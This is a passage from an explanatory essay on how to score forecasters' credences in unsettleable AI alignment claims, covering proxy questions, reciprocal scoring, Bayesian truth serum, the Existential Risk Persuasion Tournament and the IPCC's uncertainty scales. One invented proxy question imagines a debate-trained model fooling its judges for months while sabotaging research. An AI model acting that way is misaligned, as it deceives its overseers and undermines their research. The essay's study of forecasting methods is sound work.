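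None of these studies scored the same people on both experiments and theory, so they can't measure the carry-over from one to the other. About thirty researchers would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 if each person's two scores were reliable, which would again take dozens of settled claims per person. Until somebody does this, it makes sense to judge each credence by the researcher's record on the most similar kind of problem. The imaginary researcher's 55% about debate training and her 80% about human judges deserve more weight if she has predicted similar experiments well. For her 2% on whether honesty can win at all, a funder would learn more from how often she has found the mistake in a faulty proof.

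## Scoring credences in claims that may never be settled

Suppose the imaginary researcher gives a credence of 70% to the claim "Developers who use debate to oversee systems far beyond human ability will often accept false answers and never find out." If the claim is true, nobody will ever know, so her credence can't receive a Brier score or any other score that compares a credence with an outcome. Forecasting researchers have tried several substitutes, including scoring people on relevant questions that can be settled sooner and on how well they predict one another's answers.

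### Proxy questions

Almost any experiment on debate bears on her claim a little, so the difficulty is finding the questions that bear on it most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed an interview for this purpose. Their distant question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and a typical interview had four steps:

1. The expert gives a credence in the distant claim.
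2. She names events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that she thinks at least 10% likely, and that would raise her credence a lot. She picks the best one.
3. She says what her credence would be if that event happened.
4. She does the same for two later dates, supposing each time that the earlier events have happened.

The result is a conditional tree, a diagram showing how different events would change the credence. The team used 24 interviews to write 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if that event did or didn't happen.

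These answers are enough to calculate what a proxy is worth to someone. Let U be the distant claim and C the claim that the proxy's answer is yes:

Value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p, q) is how much she expects her logarithmic score on U to improve if she reports her new credence p instead of her old credence q. McCaslin and colleagues divide the value by the value of learning whether U is true, which is the most that any information could be worth to her. For a credence of 70%, that maximum is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.611.

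The researcher might consider these three proxies for her claim about debate. All the numbers are invented.

| Proxy question, to settle by the end of 2028 | Chance of yes | Credence in U after yes | Credence in U after no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a debate between the strongest models, do non-experts choose the correct one of two answers at least 75% of the time? | 20% | 50% | 75% | 3.7% |
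| Does anyone publish a computer-checked proof that some rules let honesty win even on problems that split only into delicate arguments? | 30% | 55% | 76% | 3.6% |
| Does a developer report that a debate-trained model fooled its judges for months while it sabotaged research? | 1% | 97% | 69.7% | 0.4% |

For the judge experiment, a yes would lower her credence from 70% to 50%, which gives D = 0.087. A no would raise it only to 75%, which gives D = 0.006. Weighted by the chances of a yes (20%) and a no (80%), these average 0.022, or 3.7% of 0.611. Her credences after each answer, weighted the same way, must average to her present credence, and they do, since 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 75% = 70%.

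The sabotage report would nearly convince her, but she thinks it is so unlikely that waiting for it is almost pointless. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that experts tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events like this one.

They compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to settle by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. But their best question, about an AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, had only 6.3% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular ones. Even a well-chosen proxy will usually leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The evidence for the method is also thin, since it comes from eight people who made some of their forecasts in under a minute.

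### Theorems as proxies

Known limits rule out the theorem in the table for protocols that use human judgement only as a black box, but it might still hold for a different kind of protocol. The proxy's value depends on how quickly people can find proofs. Suppose the researcher gives the theorem a 40% chance of being true, and would give U 55% if it is true and 80% if it isn't. The table assumes a 75% chance that somebody proves the theorem by the end of 2028 if it is true, which makes the chance of a published proof 30%. If that 75% were only 25%, the proxy's value would fall from 3.6% to 0.9%, because a proof would be less likely to appear and she would learn very little from the lack of one.

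AI systems now prove open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, so a theorem about debate could be settled in months instead of decades. Their speed also makes a failure to find a proof more informative, provided that somebody tried. A good proxy question should therefore specify the attempt, for example that three leading AI systems will each spend a week looking for a proof and a week looking for a disproof.

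### Proxies for people who disagree

McCaslin and colleagues also measure how far a proxy would reduce a disagreement. They use logarithmic scores for this too, but percentage points are easier to follow. Suppose a colleague gives U 40%, 30 points below the researcher. He thinks the judge experiment has an even chance of success, and he would move to 25% after a success and 55% after a failure. They would be 25 points apart after a success and 20 after a failure, so both should expect the experiment to bring them closer together.

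He doesn't think people can learn much about real systems from theorems, though, so a proof would leave him at 40%. The gap would shrink to 15 points if the proof appeared and grow to 36 if it didn't. Weighted by the researcher's own odds of a proof, the average gap is still 30 points. The theorem and the experiment are worth about the same to her, but only the experiment is likely to help settle the argument.

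People who disagree about AI risk seem to differ in what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants in two groups, one that gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and one that gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that theoretical arguments usually left the sceptics unmoved, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about alignment research. A funder who wants evidence that both groups will accept should ask each group to suggest proxies before paying for any.

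The weak point of every proxy is its link to the distant claim. Once the judge experiment is over, we can score the researcher's 20%, but never the 50% or the 75%. She could forecast every proxy perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about U from each one. We can at least check whether she changes her mind by as much as she said she would, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing when their questions start to settle in 2030.

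### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without using the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best way to guess its median is to estimate the truth.

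This can go wrong if everyone settles on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is hard to accept for debate, because careful researchers reach very different conclusions about it.

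Their mathematical model makes the difficulty clearer. Each forecaster pays a cost C(e) for effort e and gets a noisy estimate of the true value θ. She then submits a forecast f, and her payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average forecast, α is how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The model assumes that people's estimates are unbiased and that their errors are independent. Her own estimate is then also her best guess at the average, so she reports it, and a bigger prize buys more effort. But if the same paper has misled everyone, they will predict each other's mistake correctly and collect the prize.

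A forecaster who has found something new may even lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams would probably find it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A 10% chance seems reasonable for an obscure news article, but a previously unnoticed flaw in a proof is much harder to find. If each person's chance is 0.1%, all 50 will miss it 95% of the time. A funder needs to hear from the researcher who found the flaw, but she would earn more by forecasting as though the proof were sound.

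#### The test

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on ordinary accuracy. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery.

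The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate, rescaled so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between ordinary and reciprocal scoring could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the control group (−0.32).

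So people who have to predict experts' forecasts do try to work out the truth, at least when they can look up relevant data, such as last week's oil price. It is less clear that they would do so for a claim about debate, because reading what prominent researchers have said may be a much easier way to predict the panel's forecasts than studying the proofs.

In the summer of 2020, the team had also used the method on questions without clear answers. Two groups of accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, they badly underestimated the epidemic. Their combined median for deaths in 2020, without new policies, was 280,000, and the real figure was just under 379,000. In a later survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other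 than their true belief, though usually something close to it.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. This limit is sensible because the method cannot expose a mistake that both groups share.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, who studies decision-making, proposed a different method in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for the share of respondents they expect to give each answer. A person who chooses answer k scores

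ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is this person's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and is meant to make people answer honestly. The second term rewards accurate predictions.

The method works only if people's own views shape what they expect of others. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of researchers believe debate breaks. Someone who believes it should treat her own view as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' theorem, she gives that figure a 75% chance and expects 50% of her colleagues to agree with her. Someone who doesn't believe it gives the higher figure a one in three chance and expects about 33% of colleagues to believe that debate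 breaks. Believers therefore expect their view to be more common than non-believers expect it to be.

If the survey is large and everyone else answers honestly, a believer expects 0.11 from the first term for saying "breaks" and −0.19 for saying "doesn't break". A non-believer expects −0.28 for saying "breaks" and 0.05 for saying "doesn't break", so both do best by telling the truth.

The incentive to answer honestly disappears if everyone already knows what the field thinks. After a poll reports that 84% of researchers agree with a statement, they will all predict 84% in the next one. If the share hasn't changed, "agree" and "disagree" both score ln 1 = 0 on the first term. Someone who knows that her views are unusual also has little reason to treat them as evidence about anyone else's.

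Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Frank and others in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. The method could help if researchers whose salaries depend on debate are reluctant to say that debate fails. But it rewards honest answers whether or not they are correct.

Prelec and his colleagues later suggested a way to find the true answer, which is to choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and wins. The method could also expose a faulty theorem if the few people who had spotted the mistake knew that most readers had missed it, but it won't work for an error that nobody has noticed.

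### What alignment researchers know about each other

In a 2024 survey, the software company AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers to rate research directions and then to predict how the community would rate them. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes their predictions as impressively accurate. The researchers correctly predicted that their colleagues would be most enthusiastic about testing models and examining their internal workings, and least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches.

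AE Studio calls the researchers "well-calibrated", but its survey tested only how well they predicted one another's views. The respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they are unlikely to have regarded the most popular directions as proven solutions. AE Studio suspects that some directions are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. A researcher who understood perfectly what was popular would predict the ratings very well, even if she knew nothing about whether a method such as debate works.

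Respondents also misjudged their peers' views. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. Such mistakes are a particular danger for reciprocal scoring. If each group thinks the other expects AGI soon, both may forecast an early date that few of them believe, and their close agreement would look like a strong consensus. Prelec's rule would pick the later date here, because it was more popular than people predicted. We should know by 2029 whether that was right.

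### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get good forecasts of distant risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, and they also paid for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

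Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for events by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The organisers suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

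That pattern has an innocent explanation too, because someone may think the danger will come late. But the same people also overestimated how worried *others* were about AI in the long run, which is harder to explain this way.

The format may partly explain this. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls to find the source of disagreements. The tournament is therefore better evidence about slow, written exchanges than about discussion in general.

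The same comments cited the institute's survey of the public, in which people who gave the risk of extinction as odds put it about a million times lower than people who gave a percentage. One of the institute's staff thought that tournament participants would be less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested this. It would be wise to ask for any very small credence both as odds and as a percentage.

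People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts also gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. That top fifth was only five people, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting their estimates more. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group who often talk to one another.

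### What the settled questions revealed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both groups were clearly more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

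Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

All four results depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are not independent reasons to trust the experts more. If we treat them as a single result and use the average probabilities for each group, the evidence favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the ratio would be about 65 to 1. Both ratios concern only the speed of AI progress, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

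Across all 38 questions, the institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasts, since we don't yet know who was right about the long term. But neither side can settle the argument by pointing to a better record.

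### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

People who publish credences about advanced AI often cite their record on ordinary forecasts. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, finds that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration on AGI. A record on short, well-defined questions has to be used instead, but Hadshar warns of little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

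There are good reasons to doubt that calibration on short-term questions carries over to theoretical claims about alignment. Predicting no change works well for many two-year questions, as the tournament showed, so a forecaster can build a good record by rarely predicting anything else. But the claim that debate breaks for advanced models is about what happens after a great deal has changed. Questions that settle quickly are also an unusual sample, because organisers choose ones with clear terms and published answers. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on those questions and still not know how often her 70% predictions come true when the terms are vague and the evidence is mostly argument.

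Calibration may carry over to some extent, because a forecaster who is careless about probabilities on easy questions will probably be careless on hard ones. A bad record should therefore lower trust in a forecaster more than a good record should raise it. Definitions can't remove the problem either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single estimate.

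More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030, which will show whether the people who forecast well over three years also did so over eight. None of these questions is about whether an alignment method works. To learn whether forecasting skill extends to such questions, researchers would have to record their credences in open theorems and in the results of planned oversight experiments now, along with how each outcome would change their view of debate.

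## The IPCC's scales for confidence and likelihood

If a claim may never be settled, readers can't judge a 70% credence in it by waiting for the outcome, so they would at least like to know how much evidence it rests on. Climate scientists have had to report this for thousands of findings, and their rules for doing so are the closest precedent for putting numbers on theoretical claims about alignment. For ten years those rules attached odds to expert judgements of this kind, but the scientists who later revised the rules removed the odds.

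### Why climate scientists needed a common vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that was founded in 1988 and has 195 member governments. Scientists write its reports, which summarize published research, in cycles of about seven years. The IPCC does no climate research of its own. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways to limit climate change. A report takes three or four years, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two of its workshops. Outside experts review the drafts, and governments then approve the summary line by line.

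Delegates can't sensibly approve a sentence like "heatwaves will probably become more common" if each has a different probability in mind. The early reports often gave no probability. For example, a summary from the mid-1990s put the rise in surface temperature since 1900 at 0.3 to 0.6 °C but, as the IPCC (2007) later pointed out, didn't state how likely the true figure was to lie in that range. A reader could have taken the probability to be 50% or 99%.

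Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. They defined five levels of confidence by ranges of probability and asked authors to explain the evidence behind each judgement. Working Group II adopted their scale. Working Group I created a separate likelihood scale for results from statistics and models, and Working Group III used neither.

For the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued a four-page note that tried to give both scales a place. *Confidence* would describe how sure the authors were that a model, an analysis or a statement was correct. *Likelihood* would describe the probability of a well-defined outcome. Both had numbers, and the odds for confidence differed somewhat from those of 2000:

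| Level of confidence | Moss and Schneider, 2000 | IPCC, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | At least 9 in 10 |
| High | 67–95% | About 8 in 10 |
| Medium | 33–67% | About 5 in 10 |
| Low | 5–33% | About 2 in 10 |
| Very low | 5% or less | Less than 1 in 10 |

The working groups still expressed uncertainty in different ways. Working Group I mostly used likelihood and Working Group II mostly used confidence. Working Group III described only the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, because it thought numbers didn't suit research about human choices.

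### What went wrong with two numerical scales

Under the 2005 rules, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, so it was often hard to see why authors had picked one over the other. The website Understanding Uncertainty called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and compared two findings from Working Group I. The group had very high confidence that the net effect of human activity since 1750 was warming, but called it very likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming.

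Using both scales in one sentence was worse. Working Group II reported with "high confidence" that the amount of carbon absorbed by land ecosystems was "likely" to peak before mid-century. Suppose that the analysis gave this a 70% probability, and that "high confidence" meant an 80% chance that the analysis was right. The cases where the analysis is right then contribute 56 percentage points to the overall probability, and the cases where it is wrong contribute between 0 and 20. The total could be as low as 56%, which is too low to count as "likely".

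Another reader might assume that "likely" already allowed for doubts about the analysis, so that 70% was the final probability. Some teams did work that way. Working Group I's chapter on the causes of warming lowered its likelihood terms to allow for uncertainties that the statistical studies had left out, though it didn't say by how much. Other teams kept the two judgements separate, and readers had no reliable way to tell which approach a given sentence followed.

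### Why the numbers came off the confidence scale

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national academies of science, published an independent review of the IPCC. Its advice on uncertainty appears in the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, an annex to the guidance for the Fifth Assessment. The council advised IPCC authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them, to state the basis for each number, and to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.

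Working Group II's 2007 summary gave high confidence, meaning about 8 chances in 10, to the finding that adapting to climate change on coasts will be more challenging in developing countries than in developed ones. The finding is probably true on most readings, but it fails the clarity test. A clairvoyant would need to know whether it has to hold for every pair of countries or only on average, and whether the challenge is measured in money, lives or the amount of land people abandon. "Debate breaks for advanced models" has the same fault, and the reviewers wanted authors to stop attaching numbers such as 70% to claims this vague.

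The IPCC responded by keeping the five confidence levels but removing the odds attached to them. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) instructs authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Confidence now summarises how good the evidence is and how far specialists agree, while likelihood terms still have numerical probabilities.

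The case against numbers is stronger for vague claims than for claims with little evidence. Authors can often fix a vague claim by rewriting it, as with the precise versions of "debate breaks". Thin evidence is harder to fix, but a person who has read three weak studies still has some credence, and a government deciding how high to build a sea wall will act on some credence whether or not scientists state one. The reviewers didn't object to subjective probability itself. They also recommended formal expert elicitation for key results where practical, so they presumably thought expert judgement could sometimes support a number.

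Dropping the odds solved the problem of false precision, but partly by making the IPCC's confidence levels impossible to score. Under the 2005 rules, about 8 in 10 high-confidence findings should have turned out to be true, so a critic could eventually have checked the IPCC's calibration. Since 2010, no particular share would count as right.

### What an author team does

Under the 2010 rules, a team assessing a possible finding works roughly as follows:

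1. *Private judgements.* Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the figures in earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts, much as experts do in the IDEA protocol.
2. *Evidence.* The team considers what types of evidence exist (theory, observations, models, expert judgement), how much there is, how good it is, and whether it points the same way. It then calls the evidence limited, medium or robust. Several independent lines of good evidence usually make the best case.
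3. *Agreement.* The team judges whether agreement is low, medium or high across the whole scientific community, and not just among its own members.
4. *Confidence.* If the evidence is robust or agreement is high, the team tries to choose one of the five levels, from very low to very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports those two facts and stops.
5. *Likelihood.* If the evidence also supports a probability, the team gives a likelihood term or, better, the number itself. It should normally have high or very high confidence before it does this, and if it has less, the finding should say so.
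6. *A traceable account.* The chapter explains how the team reached its judgement, so that a reader can follow the finding back to the evidence.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Ten studies can give consistent results because they all used the same flawed method, and specialists who know this may not believe any of them. Agreement among specialists can also mislead. The rules allow a finding with limited evidence to receive a confidence level if specialists agree about it. This is reasonable when they agree because the finding follows from well-tested physics, but it would be much less reasonable in a small field where everyone has read the same few papers.

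There is no formula for turning evidence and agreement into confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues arrange the two in a grid of nine boxes and say only that confidence rises towards the corner where both are high, so two careful teams could choose different confidence levels for the same box. The 2026 IPCC briefing suggests that authors could learn from GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence under five headings. One is indirectness, meaning that the studies concerned different people or conditions from those the decision is about. This heading clearly applies to the claim about debate, since the experiments use today's models and the claim is about later ones.

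The wording also depends on what the team knows about a quantity. If the processes behind it are poorly understood or can't be measured, the team should give no confidence level, only the terms for evidence and agreement and an explanation of what the answer depends on. If they can tell whether the quantity will rise or fall, or can estimate it to within a factor of ten, they give a confidence level when possible. They give a likelihood only if they can put a range on the quantity or assign a probability. On a strict reading, the broad claim that debate breaks would fall under the first rule and get neither a number nor a confidence level.

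Two smaller pieces of advice would suit theoretical claims well. When one finding depends on another, authors should grade them separately, so that they can report high confidence that the damage will be severe if an event happens while saying that they know little about whether it will happen. The 2005 note also told authors not to trivialise a statement just to be more confident in it, as a researcher does by retreating from "debate breaks" to "debate is not sufficient by itself".

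### The likelihood terms

The scale has seven standard terms. Authors may also use three others, which are in italics here:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| *Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| *More likely than not* | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
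| *Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, and their boundaries are meant to be fuzzy. An outcome with a probability of 97% is extremely likely, very likely and likely. Authors are supposed to choose the most informative wording, so "likely" suggests a probability below 90% but doesn't rule out a higher one. Credences of 70% and 95% that debate breaks would therefore both count as "likely", even though the difference matters to a funder. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an actual range or distribution when there is enough information to give one.

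IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea, and should describe the evidence and agreement instead. The CaML polls on alignment had no such rule for votes in the middle.

A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider giving both. For debate, that would mean reporting both a 70% chance that it breaks and a 30% chance that it holds up.

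IPCC authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. Governments argue about which findings those are. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, recounts that Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence on human influence at the meeting that approved Working Group I's 2021 summary. The authors replied that it was a statement of fact, and the delegates agreed to keep the word after "climate system" was changed to "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia also opposed the word "dominant" elsewhere because it wasn't one of the defined terms. Germany, by contrast, asked several times for statements of fact in place of graded ones.

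*Uncertainty* also criticises the scales because, if every key finding needs a grade, research that is hard to grade, such as a close study of one community, is less likely to become a key finding. This is a fair worry for theoretical work too. A single researcher's new objection to debate would have limited evidence and no agreement behind it, but it might still be the most important thing in the report.

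### Whether the rules have changed since 2010

The Fifth and Sixth Assessments both used the 2010 note, and the Seventh seems to be using it too. The 2026 briefing cites the note as the basis for confidence statements, although the IPCC has not formally endorsed the briefing. A change would now come late in the drafting. Outside experts were due to review Working Group I's first draft between 10 August and 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026) reports that the authors met in Tanzania in November to go through the comments, and that one chapter alone had received more than 4,000.

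Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), who include Mastrandrea, propose an updated framework for research on whether climate policies have worked. Under it, report authors would base their confidence on systematic reviews wherever these exist. Such reviews use a fixed method to search for and appraise all the relevant studies.

The briefing also rules out letting AI assign the grades, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence is a reason to test the models, but it only weakly supports excluding them, since the 2010 note warns human authors about it too.

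### Climate sensitivity: a finding with both scales

*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Three assessments in a row have graded it:

| Assessment | Likely range | Best estimate | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 2–4.5 °C | About 3 °C | Very unlikely below 1.5 °C; values well above 4.5 °C "cannot be excluded" |
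| Fifth (2013) | 1.5–4.5 °C (high confidence) | None | Extremely unlikely below 1 °C (high confidence); very unlikely above 6 °C (medium confidence) |
| Sixth (2021) | 2.5–4 °C (high confidence) | 3 °C | Very likely above 2 °C (high confidence) and below 5 °C (medium confidence) |

The phrase "cannot be excluded" belongs to neither scale. The Fourth Assessment apparently treated high values as too poorly understood to be given a probability, and the 2005 rules offered no good way to say so. Under the 2010 rules, the Fifth Assessment could give a probability for high values and add that confidence in it was only medium.

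The upper limit is harder to establish because of how sensitivity is calculated. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre. As the surface warms, the Earth sends more energy back to space, and the warming stops when this offsets the extra 4 watts. If each degree of warming sends back λ (lambda) watts per square metre, the sensitivity is 4/λ. With λ at 1.3, that is about 3.1 °C. If the true value of λ is 0.5 higher, the sensitivity falls to 2.2 °C, but if it is 0.5 lower, the sensitivity rises to 5 °C. Equal errors in λ therefore move the top of the range about twice as far as the bottom.

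The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 2.5 °C wide in 2007, 3 °C wide in 2013 and 1.5 °C wide in 2021. It widened in 2013 because some studies of observed warming gave lower values than other research, and this disagreement also led the IPCC to give no best estimate. By 2021 the IPCC could draw on the physics of individual processes, the warming measured so far, the climates of the distant past, and relationships found across models. These sources have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement was strong evidence for the narrower range.

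In the 2021 finding, the likelihood is the probability of a sensitivity above 5 °C, given what the authors know, and the confidence is a rating of how solid that knowledge is. Someone who plans for the worst case should expect new research to shift the probability of a value above 5 °C more than the probability of one below 2 °C. Readers can't tell from a single credence in a claim about debate how easily new evidence would change it, unless its author adds a note on this.

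### Ice-sheet collapse: a finding with poor evidence

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes down towards the interior. If warm water melts the edge, the ice may retreat into ever deeper water and flow out faster as it goes. Tall ice cliffs might also collapse under their own weight. Nobody has observed either process destroy a large ice sheet, and models give different estimates of how fast it could happen.

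The Fourth Assessment left rapid changes in ice flow out of its projections of sea level, and said so. Its highest figure for the end of the century was 59 cm. Anyone who missed the caveat could easily have taken this for the worst case, but it covered only the processes that could be calculated. A levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the top, as *Uncertainty* points out. The 2010 note therefore encourages authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes, with numbers if possible and in words if not. It also reserves "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and asks authors to explain why they are reporting such a finding.

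Jonathan Bamber and colleagues tried to put numbers on the ice sheets by asking experts. Their 2019 paper, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's model. The combined panel gave these figures for how much melting and collapsing ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100:

| Warming by 2100 | Median | 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
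| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The panel's figures implied at least a 5% chance that sea level would rise by more than 2 metres in the hotter case, once other causes such as the expansion of warming water were included.

These numbers are limited because they come from the ice-sheet panel described earlier, in which some experts received either no weight or all of it, depending on which seed questions the analysts used. Those questions could also test only what experts knew about how ice sheets had behaved so far. But the panel produced a range for outcomes that an earlier assessment had left out.

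The Sixth Assessment used the judgements of Bamber's panel but kept them out of its main projection. For very high emissions, it projected with medium confidence that the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. This range covers only processes that it judged reasonably well understood. It also gave a second projection, labelled "low confidence", which drew on the panel's judgements and on a model in which ice cliffs collapse. The middle two thirds of that projection ran from 0.63 to 1.60 metres. The summary for governments warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out.

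Giving two separate projections was better than leaving the ice sheets out, or averaging everything into one range, which would have hidden how much better supported some parts were than others. But to choose a height for the sea wall, the person building it has to decide how much weight to give each projection, which is difficult. Suppose she wants the chance of a rise above 1.6 metres, and takes it to be about 17% on the second projection and close to zero on the first. Her answer is about 5% if she gives the second projection a weight of 30%, and about 12% if she gives it 70%. She can't get the weight from the words "low confidence", because the IPCC has attached no number to them since 2010.

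## How the IPCC's scales have performed, and a version for alignment claims

The builder of the sea wall can't turn "low confidence" into a number, and she may not understand the phrase the way the IPCC's scientists meant it. Since 2009, researchers have counted the graded terms in IPCC reports, questioned the scientists who choose them, and tested how ordinary readers interpret them.

### How authors choose the terms

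IPCC authors grade far more of their findings than they used to. *Uncertainty* recounts that in 2017 Mach and colleagues found an increase from the Fourth Assessment to the Fifth, and in 2020 Janzwood found a further increase in three special reports. The Fourth Assessment's summaries for governments averaged 4.3 graded terms per page, while the 2019 summaries on land and on the oceans and ice had about 11.

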